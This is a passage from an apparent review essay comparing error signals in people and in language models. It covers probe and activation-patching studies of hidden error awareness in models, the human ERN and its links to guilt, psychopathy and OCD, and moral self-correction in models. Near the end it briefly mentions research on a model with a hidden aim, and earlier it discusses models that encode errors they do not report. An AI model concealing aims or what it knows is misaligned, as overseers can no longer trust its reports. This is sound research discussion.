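| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
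| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

This looks like the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own turn, but the comparison is less strict. Tsui used the same error in both places. Here, the model's own wrong answers come from questions it couldn't answer, while the planted ones also cover the many questions it could. When Gemma replaced a planted answer, it was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it usually knew the correct answer. Similarly, a person who knows that Melbourne hosted the 1956 Olympics will reject Sydney no matter who suggested it.

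The criterion (c) also moved towards neutral, from −1.14 for the model's own answers to −0.14 for unrelated ones. The model endorsed at least 97% of right answers in every condition, and when that rate stays fixed, endorsing a smaller share of wrong answers moves c towards zero. The shift therefore doesn't show that the model was more lenient with its own work.

### Predicting which errors the model can fix

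If the model's state after it answers included knowledge of the correct answer, that state should predict which revisions will succeed. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which revisions succeeded with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence and verdict strength were both close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.53.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. The result beats chance but is a weak basis for deciding which answers to revise. Qwen 2.5 7B scored slightly higher on the same kind of questions, at 0.68.

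Gemma reached 0.86 on a different task, labeling whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. But a probe for fixable errors trained on either task scored close to chance on the other. A probe for the verdict trained on the sentence task scored 0.93 on the trivia questions, though transfer failed in the other direction. Judging that an answer is wrong may therefore be partly similar across tasks, while knowing how to fix it depends on the subject.

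### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the state at the line break affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 questions. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, so the model could no longer tell which answer it was judging. Its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at the line break only, in one of the layers through which the model processes each token. With the best layer, d′ rose to 0.89:

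share of sensitivity restored = (0.89 − 0.09) ÷ (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%

Restoring the activations at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read the coming verdict there too.

However, removing the activations at the line break had almost no effect. Removing those at the last token of the answer eliminated the model's sensitivity in the early and middle layers, and removing both reduced sensitivity further in some of the layers where it had begun to recover. At layer 27, for example, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token's activations removed and 0.31 with both removed. The line break seems to hold a second copy of information also available from the answer, so it is sufficient for much of the verdict but not necessary.

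Another possible explanation for the 74% is that the restored activations also contained the identity of the answer, which later layers then evaluated. The swaps in the confidence experiment make this less likely, because those activations came from a different question and still pushed stated confidence in the expected direction. But nobody ran the same swaps on the Y or N verdict.

### A signal that doesn't improve reasoning

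Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mathematics. They trained a linear probe on 100 competition problems to predict, from the activations at the end of a model's written working, whether its final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. The same model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong solutions and 4.87 for its correct ones. Probes for four other models scored lower on new problems, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85.

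Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models.

| Intervention | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the "error" direction from the activations, at five strengths | 53% became 47% to 56% | 60% became 60% to 64% |
| Choose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
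| Retry every problem | 60% became 57% | 70% became 67% |
| Retry only the problems it got wrong | 60% became 61% | 70% became 71% |
| Blend in equal parts with activations from a correct attempt | 65% became 0% | 33% became 7% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", much as a thermometer shows a fever but can't cure it.

The results in the table also cast doubt on the diagnosis. A probe that could tell good attempts from bad ones should help choose among 12 attempts at one problem, at least one of which was usually correct. This probe did little better than random choice for the smaller model and slightly worse than random for the larger one, as one would expect if it mainly measured the problem's difficulty. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a measure of difficulty can have a high AUROC across many problems and still be useless for choosing between attempts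 at the same one.

Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had clearly higher error scores in three of four ordinary models and almost the same scores in the fourth. But each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems, because it could include only problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. In a reasoning model, right attempts had higher error scores, but the difference wasn't significant. The scores probably carry some information about the individual attempt, but much less than you would expect from the figure of 0.95.

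Difficulty could also explain why activations after the first step of working already predicted the outcome, with an AUROC of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84) on only 89 problems. A classifier that counted the words in the first step scored 0.59, and Yuan and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But the activations also depend on the problem itself, which the classifier wasn't given. Similarly, a student may realise on reading an exam question that they'll probably get it wrong, before they have made or hidden any error.

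The patching was also crude. Kumaran and colleagues restored activations to the same place in the same prompt, whereas Yuan and colleagues moved them from one text to another. Activations hold information about the words around them, so the mismatch could easily make the output incoherent. The fall to 0% is therefore weak evidence of what the error signal does. The reported percentages also fit samples of only about 23 problems for the smaller model and 15 for the larger.

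### From a verdict to a repair

The clearest result comes from retrying only the problems that the model had got wrong, as identified by the known answers. Detection was therefore perfect and no right answer could be lost, yet accuracy rose by just one point. The smaller model fixed about one in 40 of its wrong answers and the larger about one in 30. Better use of the error signal could not have helped them much, because they rarely solved those problems on a second attempt.

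This also explains how both papers can be right. In the Olympics example, a signal that Sydney fits the question badly is enough to make the model output N. To replace Sydney with Melbourne, the model must find the right city among many candidates. A yes-or-no verdict takes one bit of information, while picking one city from 1,000 takes about ten. A signal can therefore cause the verdict "wrong" without containing the correction, just as Dumsky and colleagues' participants could report an error without knowing which key they should have pressed.

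Yuan and colleagues tested whether changing the error signal makes a model's reasoning correct, and found that their interventions didn't repair it. They didn't test whether changing the signal makes the model call its reasoning wrong, which is closer to what Kumaran and colleagues tested on trivia answers. The signal may still contribute to that verdict or to a decision to go back, so "diagnostic, not causal" is too broad a description of it.

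### How much the activations add

A probe that predicts errors well may rely only on information that is also available without activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built the best predictor they could from the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then measured how much adding activations improved prediction, using two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions about cybersecurity.

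In one task, the models had to recall entries from security catalogues, and an error was an invented identifier. Adding activations to the other evidence raised the AUROC by about 0.004 in both models, for example from 0.971 to 0.975 in Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, it raised Llama's AUROC by 0.039, from 0.769 to 0.808. Activations alone detected Llama's invented identifiers with an AUROC of 0.91, but they added little in that task because the other evidence already gave 0.97.

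Yuan and colleagues compared their probe with several outside measures one at a time, including agreement among five answers, which scored 0.82. The probe's advantage over all of the measures combined might be smaller. However, the outside predictor had learned from labelled answers, which a model reviewing its own work doesn't have. Overlap between the internal and outside evidence also doesn't show that the activations play no part in producing the answer. If they help produce the answer and its probabilities, we would expect both to reflect much of the information in the activations.

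### Knowing when to stop

Reasoning models seem to have information about whether their answers are correct that they don't fully use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on activations at each intermediate answer in a reasoning trace to predict whether that answer was correct. All the probes had AUROCs above 0.7 on new problems of the same kind, and the best exceeded 0.9. The probes could also predict, less accurately, whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it.

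The researchers then stopped a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B as soon as their probe's confidence in an answer passed a threshold. This cut token use by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A stricter threshold cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. The model had been rechecking answers that the probe could already identify from its activations as probably right, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection only confirms an earlier answer.

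Stopping early at a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when the probe decided when to stop, for a similar number of tokens. But a probe that measured only the difficulty of the problem could also save tokens, by stopping sooner on easy ones. A probe trained on school arithmetic was almost useless on logic puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.56, so it can't have found a general signal of being right.

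### What triggers a change of course

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on the stored evaluation by backtracking. The best evidence about what triggers backtracking comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). Ward, Lin and colleagues ran the same reasoning traces through a base Llama model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it, and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before the places where the trace changed course. For each model, they subtracted the average activation from these activations to get a direction.

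Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. Training on reasoning traces apparently connected something already present in the base model to a new behaviour. The direction didn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more general.

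The direction may not represent an error, however. It was active through much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Even random noise made the model write "wait" more often. Ward and colleagues call the direction one component of the mechanism, and they studied only one reasoning model. They counted words that signal reconsideration, not successful corrections, so the link to the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found is still a guess.

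A model can also reverse its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of text. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then moved to another, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests the model had started from a superficial match and then improved on it.

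### Checking a sum before working it out

A check can also fail because it happens too early. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judge a worked sum. A typical example contains the equation 5 + 8 = 16, followed by the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. They used an approximate form of activation patching to identify the parts of each model that caused the verdict "invalid".

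All four models relied heavily on components that compare the numbers in the text. If the text says that 5 + 8 = 16 but gives Jane 13 apples, these components respond to the mismatch between 16 and 13 without computing the sum. They would miss the error if the text repeated it and gave Jane 16 apples. The models did compute the correct sum, but mostly in higher layers, after the middle layers had done the check.

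When the researchers copied activations from the higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. Here, in contrast to the failed interventions in mathematics, the model had already computed the correct result, and the intervention only had to deliver it to the part that did the checking. The improvement was in small models on one-digit sums, and larger models may not check their work in the same way.

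### Human and model signals compared

The ERN only partly corresponds to the state that Gemma stores after a trivia answer, because the ERN follows slips, whereas a wrong trivia answer usually comes from a mistaken belief. Kumaran and colleagues instead compare the model to a person who can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested one is wrong. Recall and recognition use partly different processes, so one can succeed when the other fails.

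The signals play a similar role in later behaviour in people and in Gemma. Kumaran cites studies in which people's confidence predicted whether they would change their minds, and in which people traded speed for accuracy differently after a choice they were unsure of. Gemma's stored state predicts whether it will revise or withhold an answer. But the model experiments examined one answer at a time, whereas post-error slowing in people affects the next, unrelated trial.

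Models and humans are harder to compare on how independent the error signal is from the original choice. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probe score was almost uncorrelated with the answer's token probabilities (0.02). But the same weights produce both the answer and its evaluation, so a false belief stored in them can affect both. That may be one reason the model endorsed most of its wrong answers.

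The table sets out what the studies found and marks what they haven't tested.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | ERN 50 to 100 ms after a wrong response, Pe at about 200 to 500 ms | At the line break after the answer, before the request to check it. Not tested in the trivia study: the moment when the model first writes the answer |
| Independence from the choice | Later evidence, or a partly separate signal, can contradict the choice | Nearly unrelated to token probabilities among wrong answers, but produced by the same weights |
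| Awareness or report | People correct some errors that they don't report; the Pe is larger for errors they notice | The stored state affects the verdict and stated confidence. Not tested: whether any awareness goes with it |
| Later adjustment | Slower responses after an error, and in some tasks fewer errors | Revises or withholds the answer. Not tested: more care on the next question |
| Affect | The ERN grew when errors cost more, but changing people's mood had little effect | Not tested |
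| Lasting learning | As people learn a task, the brain's error response moves from the feedback to the action itself | The weights don't change while the model answers. Not tested: whether the signal influences what a model learns in training |

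## Error signals, guilt and conscience in people

The ERN follows even errors that wrong nobody, such as pressing the left key for a right-pointing arrow. In studies that van Noordt and Segalowitz describe, it was larger when errors cost people more money. If it is also larger when errors cost someone else money, it may have something to do with guilt, the bad feeling people have when they believe they have harmed or wronged someone.

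Guilt also goes beyond an ordinary flanker error, because it involves moral judgement and often a wish to make amends.

### When someone else pays for the error

Jansen and de Bruijn (2020), in *Mistakes that matter*, paired each participant with a second person who secretly worked with the experimenters. The participant did the flanker task while the second person sat alongside and counted the errors. In one condition, errors cost nobody anything. In another, each error took 20 cents from the participant's €10 bonus, and in a third, from the other person's.

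The researchers expected people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms to respond especially strongly to errors that had bad consequences for someone else. They invited people from an online survey of more than 1,200 who had scored low or high on a questionnaire about symptoms such as checking, washing and unwanted thoughts. They excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis and analysed data from 27 low scorers and 24 high scorers. The table gives the average ERN in microvolts, at the electrode where it was largest, and the participants' own ratings from 0 to 100.

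| Group and measure | Nobody loses money | Participant loses | Other person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms: ERN | −13.5 | −12.8 | −14.8 |
| High symptoms: afraid of making mistakes | 49.9 | 51.1 | 69.4 |
| High symptoms: felt responsible for mistakes | 64.3 | 72.1 | 81.2 |
| Low symptoms: ERN | −11.3 | −13.0 | −12.3 |
| Low symptoms: afraid of making mistakes | 35.0 | 42.9 | 46.5 |
| Low symptoms: felt responsible for mistakes | 48.6 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

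The ERN is a negative wave, so −14.8 is a larger response than −12.8. In the high-symptom group, errors that harmed the other person produced a larger ERN than errors that harmed the participant. The low-symptom group showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of error.

The result is fragile. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and only at one of three electrodes. The test of whether the two groups responded differently to the three conditions was not significant when electrode was ignored (p = 0.091). The high-symptom group's ERN was also not reliably larger when the other person lost than when nobody lost anything. If harm to another person enlarges the signal, the difference should have been clearest there.

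Across all participants, those whose rated fear of making mistakes rose most when the other person's money was at stake also tended to show the greatest increase in the ERN. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.36, so changes in fear accounted for about 13% of the variation in the change in the ERN. Felt responsibility didn't correlate with the ERN, although participants felt most responsible when the other person stood to lose. Jansen and de Bruijn conclude that the larger ERN probably came from anxiety about the other person's loss and not from the feeling of responsibility itself.

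People can fear costing someone money because they care about that person or because they dread the embarrassment. Jansen and de Bruijn cite an experiment by Hajcak and colleagues in which the ERN was larger when another person was evaluating the participant. In Jansen and de Bruijn's own study, the second person counted errors in every condition, so being watched can't by itself explain the difference between conditions. But being watched is probably more embarrassing when you are losing the observer's money.

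A signal that follows fear would also fit other evidence that people react to errors as mild threats. *Errors Are Aversive* reports that people startled more strongly after making errors. Jansen and de Bruijn describe work by Riesel and colleagues, who found that punishing errors enlarged the ERN most in generally anxious people.

In *Social context effects on error-related brain activity*, García Alanis, Baker and colleagues (2019) told 78 people that they were either competing or cooperating with another person, whose responses were actually simulated by a computer. An error hurt only the participant's own chances in the competitive group, but also threatened the teammate's reward in the cooperative group. The difference between the brain waves after errors and after correct responses averaged 5.7 microvolts in competition and 4.3 in cooperation, the opposite of what would be expected if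 harm to others determined the size of the signal.

The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because competitors had to beat their opponent while teammates only had to do well enough together. A single error may therefore have mattered less to a team. García Alanis and colleagues also found a larger ERN in people who valued warm relationships, mainly when they were competing. They conclude that the ERN depends on how relevant the incentives are to the person. On this account, someone who only cares about winning would show a large ERN, and so could someone who cares about others and finds their losses highly relevant.

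### Errors that hurt someone

Losing 20 cents is a small harm, and De Bruijn, Jansen and Overgaauw (2019) used unpleasant noise instead in *Enhanced error-related brain activations for mistakes that harm others*. Twenty-seven students did the flanker task while a partner on the other side of a screen counted their errors by listening for a sound over headphones. The sound was soft in one condition and a loud blast in the other. The students believed that the partner heard the blasts, but the partner was again working with the experimenters and heard none during the task.

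The students had heard both sounds during practice, and rated the blast 5.7 out of 7 for unpleasantness and the soft sound 1.6. During the task they heard neither, so an error looked and sounded the same to them in both conditions. Errors that they thought had hurt their partner upset them more than harmless ones (5.0 out of 7 compared with 2.7) and produced a larger ERN, but the Pe didn't change.

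This is better evidence than the money experiment that harm to others affects the early signal, because the students had nothing to lose themselves and the partner counted their errors in both conditions. But the students also said they tried harder when errors would hurt their partner, and closer attention to the arrows could enlarge the ERN by itself.

The effect also doesn't appear in every experiment. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, errors that affected another person enlarged the ERN when participants had taken oxytocin, a hormone that may make people more attentive to social cues, but not when they had taken a placebo. De Bruijn and colleagues suggest that the harm was too indirect, because the other person couldn't see the errors and lost only part of a vague chance of a shared prize. *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions* (Czeszumski,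 Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) cites other work in which the social situation made no apparent difference to the ERN after people's own errors.

All these harms were accidents, whereas the woman who lied about being ill did so deliberately. An experiment on deliberate harm would be closer to her case. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* (Van Heck, Driessen and colleagues, 2017) reports one that partly fits, run at a science festival in Amsterdam. Visitors pressed a large red button that gave another visitor a painful electric shock, then changed places and pressed it to shock themselves. In the 55 people whose data the researchers analysed, the voltage 20 to 70 milliseconds after the press was more negative when the shock went to someone else.

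Van Heck and colleagues call this wave an ERN and conclude that people feel more conflict when they hurt others than when they hurt themselves. But nobody had made an error, since the instructions told them to press the button. Correct responses also produce a small negative wave, and the study had no harmless button press for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the wave had to do with pain. Everyone shocked the other person first and themselves second, so the wave could have shrunk because the task had become familiar. The size of the difference did not correlate significantly with psychopathic traits, though one might expect it to if the difference reflected concern for the victim.

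### Guilt in brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it can't separate the first tenth of a second after an error from what follows. But it locates activity much better than EEG does. Researchers have used it to test whether the medial frontal region that probably produces the ERN is also active when people harm someone.

Koban, Corradi Dell'Acqua and Vuilleumier, in *Integration of Error Agency and Representation of Others' Pain*, scanned people who took turns at a visual task with a friend outside the scanner. The friend received painful stimulation after half of the errors, whether the participant or the friend had made them. Errors followed by pain produced more activity than other errors in the medial frontal cortex and in the anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of one's own feelings. The left insula and part of the lateral frontal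 cortex responded more strongly to errors followed by pain when the participant had made them.

The brain responds more strongly to a friend's pain when one has caused it. This stronger response is closer to guilt because it depends on who was responsible, whereas a response to the pain alone could be sympathy. Koban and colleagues propose that the insula combines information about what the other person feels and who was responsible, and the resulting signal may guide later behaviour.

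*The voice of conscience* describes an experiment that also gave people a chance to make amends. Participants estimated numbers of dots alongside anonymous partners. If either or both answered wrongly, the partner would receive pain, and the participant could choose to take on some of it. Participants took on more pain when they alone had answered wrongly. In those cases, the insula was also more active on both sides, as was the anterior midcingulate cortex, which lies within the region that probably produces the ERN.

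The partners were anonymous, so participants had less reason to take the pain just to protect their reputation, although the experimenters could still see their choices. Of the experiments on harm to others, this one goes furthest through the six steps. It links an error the person is responsible for with an attempt to put things right, and a brain region involved in error monitoring was active in the process.

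Later research separates how badly someone was hurt from how responsible the participant was. According to *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, earlier studies linked more severe harm with activity in the insula and in regions used to think about other people's minds, and greater responsibility with activity in the midcingulate cortex. Guilt and error monitoring may therefore overlap mainly in registering one's own responsibility, with other regions registering the harm to the victim.

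The same paper predicts that severity of harm influences guilt more than shame, and that responsibility influences shame more than guilt, especially when others can see who was responsible. If so, a brain region that tracks responsibility isn't specific to guilt. Jansen and de Bruijn point out that the midcingulate cortex also responds to anxiety, unpleasant feelings and the sight of other people's pain. Activity there is therefore consistent with guilt but isn't enough to show that a person feels it.

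Yu, Koban and colleagues, in *A Generalizable Multivariate Brain Pattern for Interpersonal Guilt*, looked for a more specific signature of guilt by training a classifier on patterns of activity across the brain. The signature they found was distributed across multiple regions. Such a pattern can include the error-monitoring region without depending on it more than on the others.

Error detection and guilt share circuitry, but that doesn't establish that one produces the other. The heart beats faster both when people run and when they are frightened, but running doesn't produce fear. The medial frontal cortex might contribute the same operation to error detection and guilt, or it might react to anything important and unpleasant. Scanning alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to interfere with error detection and see whether guilt changed.

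### People who feel little guilt

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that psychologists rate in degrees, usually on four groups of traits: interpersonal (such as deceitfulness), affective (such as shallow emotion, callousness and a lack of empathy and guilt), lifestyle (such as impulsiveness) and antisocial behaviour. If the early error signal were enough to produce guilt, people with strong psychopathic traits should lack the signal too.

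Most people with such traits can tell right from wrong. Seara-Cardoso, Sebastian and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, asked 32 men from the general public to imagine getting something they wanted at another person's expense, and to rate how guilty they would feel. Men with stronger interpersonal traits expected to feel less guilt (r = −0.53). Activity in the anterior insula rose with expected guilt in men with weaker interpersonal traits, but hardly rose in men with stronger ones.

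A second group of 32 people read the same scenarios and rated how wrong the acts were. Their ratings were not significantly related to psychopathic traits. This suggests that such traits weaken how strongly a person is moved by a moral judgement more than they weaken the judgement itself. A conscience in the sense used here requires both. The brain results are less certain than the ratings, because the link between guilt and insula activity was not significant in the group as a whole after statistical correction.

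Brazil, de Bruijn and colleagues (2009), in *Early and late components of error-monitoring in violent offenders with psychopathy*, tested error monitoring in 16 violent offenders with psychopathy and 18 healthy people, using a flanker task with letters. The two groups had ERNs of similar size and slowed down by similar amounts after errors. In one version of the task, participants had to press an extra button whenever they made an error. The offenders reported fewer of their errors and had a smaller Pe.

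Other prison studies found the same combination. In *Dysfunctional error-related processing in incarcerated youth with elevated psychopathic traits* (2016), 100 imprisoned male youths did a go/no-go task. Their psychopathy scores were unrelated to the ERN, but youths with higher scores tended to have a smaller Pe. Maurer and colleagues, whom Jansen and de Bruijn cite, also found a reduced Pe in a study of 121 imprisoned women.

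These results have more ordinary possible explanations than that people with psychopathy register their errors but aren't troubled by them. Yeung and Summerfield reported that the size of the Pe follows people's readiness to call a response wrong, and an offender who doesn't bother to press an extra button would also report fewer errors. In the imprisoned youths, antisocial traits, rather than callousness, predicted a smaller component of the Pe. In both Leiden experiments, one with money and one with noise, the Pe didn't depend on who suffered from an error, so there is little sign that it measures concern for others.

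In another sample assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist, however, higher scores were associated with a larger Pe, again with no difference in the ERN. The interpersonal and affective traits, which are the closest to a lack of conscience, were among those linked to the larger Pe.

The ERN isn't always intact either. Munro and Dywan, in *ERN varies with degree of psychopathy in an emotion discrimination task*, gave violent offenders two flanker tasks. The offenders' ERN did not differ from the comparison group's when the task used letters, but it was markedly smaller when they had to tell angry faces from fearful ones. This reduction was related to the degree of psychopathy.

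The offenders also made more errors than the comparison group on the faces but not on the letters, so they probably found the expressions harder to tell apart. Under the mismatch theory, that uncertainty alone could explain their smaller ERN. The result may therefore not mean that the error signal fails in psychopathy when emotion is involved, or that the offenders cared less about their errors.

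A study of 16 offenders could easily miss a modest reduction in the ERN. In *Response-locked component of error monitoring in psychopathy*, Vallet, Neige and colleagues (2021) pooled results from 940 people with psychopathy and found that both the ERN and the Pe were smaller than in comparison groups, so it is too simple to say that the ERN is intact in psychopathy.

But the reduction depended on the type of trait. Vallet and colleagues found a smaller ERN in people with marked impulsive and antisocial traits, but a normal one in people whose psychopathy was mainly interpersonal and affective. The latter group are manipulative and callous, and are the people most readily described as having no conscience. Evidently, people can have a normal early error signal and still feel little guilt.

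The impulsive and antisocial traits may reduce the ERN for reasons unconnected with morality. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or an addiction also have a smaller ERN on average, and neither condition is defined by a lack of guilt. Even the link between these traits and the ERN may be weak outside clinics and prisons. Boer, Wiker and colleagues (2024), in *Neural markers of error processing relate to task performance*, found that adolescents' and young adults' error signals were related to how well they did the task but not to behaviour, drug or alcohol problems.

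Psychopathy may affect how people monitor others more than how they monitor themselves. In one experiment, 18 people with psychopathy and 18 healthy people did a flanker task and also watched someone else do it. The two groups had similar brain responses to their own actions, but the psychopathic group had much weaker responses to the other person's actions, whether right or wrong. To feel guilty about hurting someone, a person has to notice both that they acted and how the act affected the other person, and only the second part looked impaired in this experiment.

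Error detection could still play a role in guilt. A normal ERN in people who feel little guilt shows that the signal isn't enough to produce guilt, but it could still be necessary, because these people may lack something else that guilt also needs.

### People who feel too responsible

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is close to the opposite case. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions that bring relief. Many have an inflated sense of responsibility for preventing harm. They may repeatedly check the gas taps to protect their family, or examine the car for damage in case they hit someone without noticing. In scrupulosity, a form of the disorder, the obsessions concern sin or moral failings, and a person may confess repeatedly to a trivial lie or to one they never told.

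The psychologist Paul Salkovskis proposed that the sense of responsibility drives obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In his theory, people with OCD take an intrusive thought about harm as a sign that they must act to prevent it. Jansen and de Bruijn's results are consistent with this, although their volunteers with high symptom scores had no diagnosis. These volunteers felt more responsible for their errors than the low-symptom group did, even when nobody had anything to lose.

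People with OCD also tend to have a larger ERN, as do undiagnosed people with many symptoms. Before anyone had discovered the ERN, Roger Pitman suggested that compulsions come from an error signal that stays high whatever the person does, so someone who has checked the tap still feels that something is wrong and checks it again. We would expect a larger ERN if he was right, and the finding raises the possibility that an overactive error signal also makes a person's conscience overactive.

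In the flanker task, people with OCD respond more strongly to errors they have really made. That doesn't by itself explain why someone checks the tap for the tenth time, or why a driver who has hit nobody goes back to look for a body, because neither has made an error. In Jansen and de Bruijn's study, the brain waves after correct responses were about the same in both groups.

The enlarged ERN also depends on what is at stake. In a study by Endrass and colleagues that Jansen and de Bruijn describe, people with OCD had a larger ERN than healthy people in an ordinary flanker task, but the difference disappeared when errors were punished. Healthy people seem to monitor their errors more closely when errors matter, while people with OCD monitor them closely all the time. This may be why Jansen and de Bruijn found no overall ERN difference between their two groups. Someone counted errors throughout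 their experiment, which may have raised the low-symptom group's monitoring to the other group's level.

If the ERN is large in OCD because every error seems important, inflated responsibility could be causing the large ERN rather than resulting from it. A man who believes that a moment's carelessness could kill his children has reason to treat errors as serious, even in a laboratory task with arrows. The ERN is also enlarged in other anxiety-related disorders, in which people mostly fear harm to themselves. This fits the correlation with fear in Jansen and de Bruijn's experiment better than it fits the idea that the ERN signals moral responsibility.

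These results are only indirect evidence about scrupulosity. The questionnaire that Jansen and de Bruijn used to select participants covers washing, checking, ordering, obsessing, hoarding and mental rituals, but has no separate scale for moral or religious worries. Someone afraid of germs and someone afraid of having sinned could therefore get the same score.

A larger error signal doesn't mean better judgement either. The two groups made about the same number of errors, and the high-symptom group didn't slow down more after them. In scrupulosity the moral judgement is often mistaken, because the person feels guilty about something trivial or something that never happened. Conscience requires telling real wrongs from imagined ones, and a signal that is stronger for both doesn't help with that.

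### How guilt develops in children

The comparisons between groups of adults do not show whether error monitoring or conscience develops first. If error monitoring is a precursor of conscience, it should appear earlier in childhood and help shape later guilt.

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues studied guilt in children between about two and four years old. An experimenter gave each child an object that she said was special to her but had rigged to fall apart in the child's hands, and the researchers watched the child's reaction. Some children looked away, became tense or showed distress even before the age of two. Those who showed more guilt over these mishaps were less inclined to break rules when they were older.

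The mishaps fall somewhere between an error and a moral wrong. The child has broken something that another person values, but by accident, and the experimenter arranged the accident. Like the typists who accepted blame for errors that a computer had inserted, the children took responsibility for something they hadn't done. Their distress may have included fear of the adult's reaction, which is hard to separate from guilt at that age.

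Kochanska's group also measured effortful control, the ability to hold back an immediate response in favour of a better one, for example by waiting for a sweet instead of grabbing it. This is the childhood ability most similar to what flanker and go/no-go tasks demand. In two studies that followed children from toddlerhood, those with less effortful control later behaved more disruptively if they were not prone to guilt, but effortful control made little difference among guilt-prone children.

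Guilt and self-control therefore seem to be partly separate ways of keeping out of trouble. A child who feels bad about past misdeeds may avoid repeating them without much deliberate restraint, and a child who feels less guilt can still behave well by restraining themselves. If guilt simply grew out of the ability to control and correct one's actions, we would not expect each to compensate so well for a lack of the other. But effortful control differs from error detection, because a child can notice that they grabbed a sweet too soon and still be unable to wait next time.

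Lawler, Hruschak and colleagues (2020), in *The error-related negativity as a neuromarker of risk or resilience*, measured error monitoring directly by recording the EEG of children aged five to seven during a go/no-go task. They chose 15 children with a large error-related negativity and 15 with a small one, and followed them for one to two years. They later measured cognitive control, emotion regulation, and symptoms such as anxiety and behaviour problems, but not guilt, so the study can't show whether a stronger early error signal leads to a stronger conscience.

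Adding a measure of guilt to a study like this would not show whether error monitoring or guilt develops first. The children Kochanska studied showed signs of guilt by the age of two, several years younger than the children in Lawler and colleagues' first recordings. An ERN at five that predicted guilt at seven could itself be the product of earlier guilt, or of parents who had taught the child to take mistakes seriously. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to measure error monitoring before the first signs of guilt.

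Even then, a fearful temperament could produce both a large error signal in the laboratory and strong guilt over a broken toy, without either leading to the other. Kochanska and her colleagues found that fearful children were more prone to guilt, and in Jansen and de Bruijn's adults the ERN increased with fear of making mistakes. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that trained some young children to monitor their errors better, without changing their fearfulness, and then compared their guilt with that of untrained children.

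## Do language models correct or confess their own moral failings?

Researchers have trained a language model to admit factual mistakes and then checked whether it also admitted to having a hidden aim. A similar experiment with young children, training them to monitor their errors and then measuring their guilt, would be hard to run. Most research on models' moral failings is simpler and concerns moral self-correction, in which a model revises biased or toxic output when told to.

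### Telling a model to avoid bias

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested Anthropic models with up to 175 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age.

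The researchers asked each question in three ways: alone, with a request for an unbiased answer, and with that request and a prompt to reason first about how to avoid bias. In the largest model, the request alone cut the bias score by about 43%, and the request and reasoning together cut it by about 84%. The effect appeared only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later reported the effect in smaller models, so 22 billion isn't a general threshold.

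In another test, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a course. With no added instruction, the largest model was 3 points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white student with the same record. When the professor asked it to ignore race and it reasoned about fairness first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student, so race still affected its decisions despite the instruction.

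In all these tests, the instruction came with the question, so the model had no first answer to revise and wasn't self-correcting in the sense used here. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, let the model answer first, then told it to keep its answer if it was very confident and otherwise to update it. The table gives the share of unbiased answers from Gemma 7B, a small open Google model.

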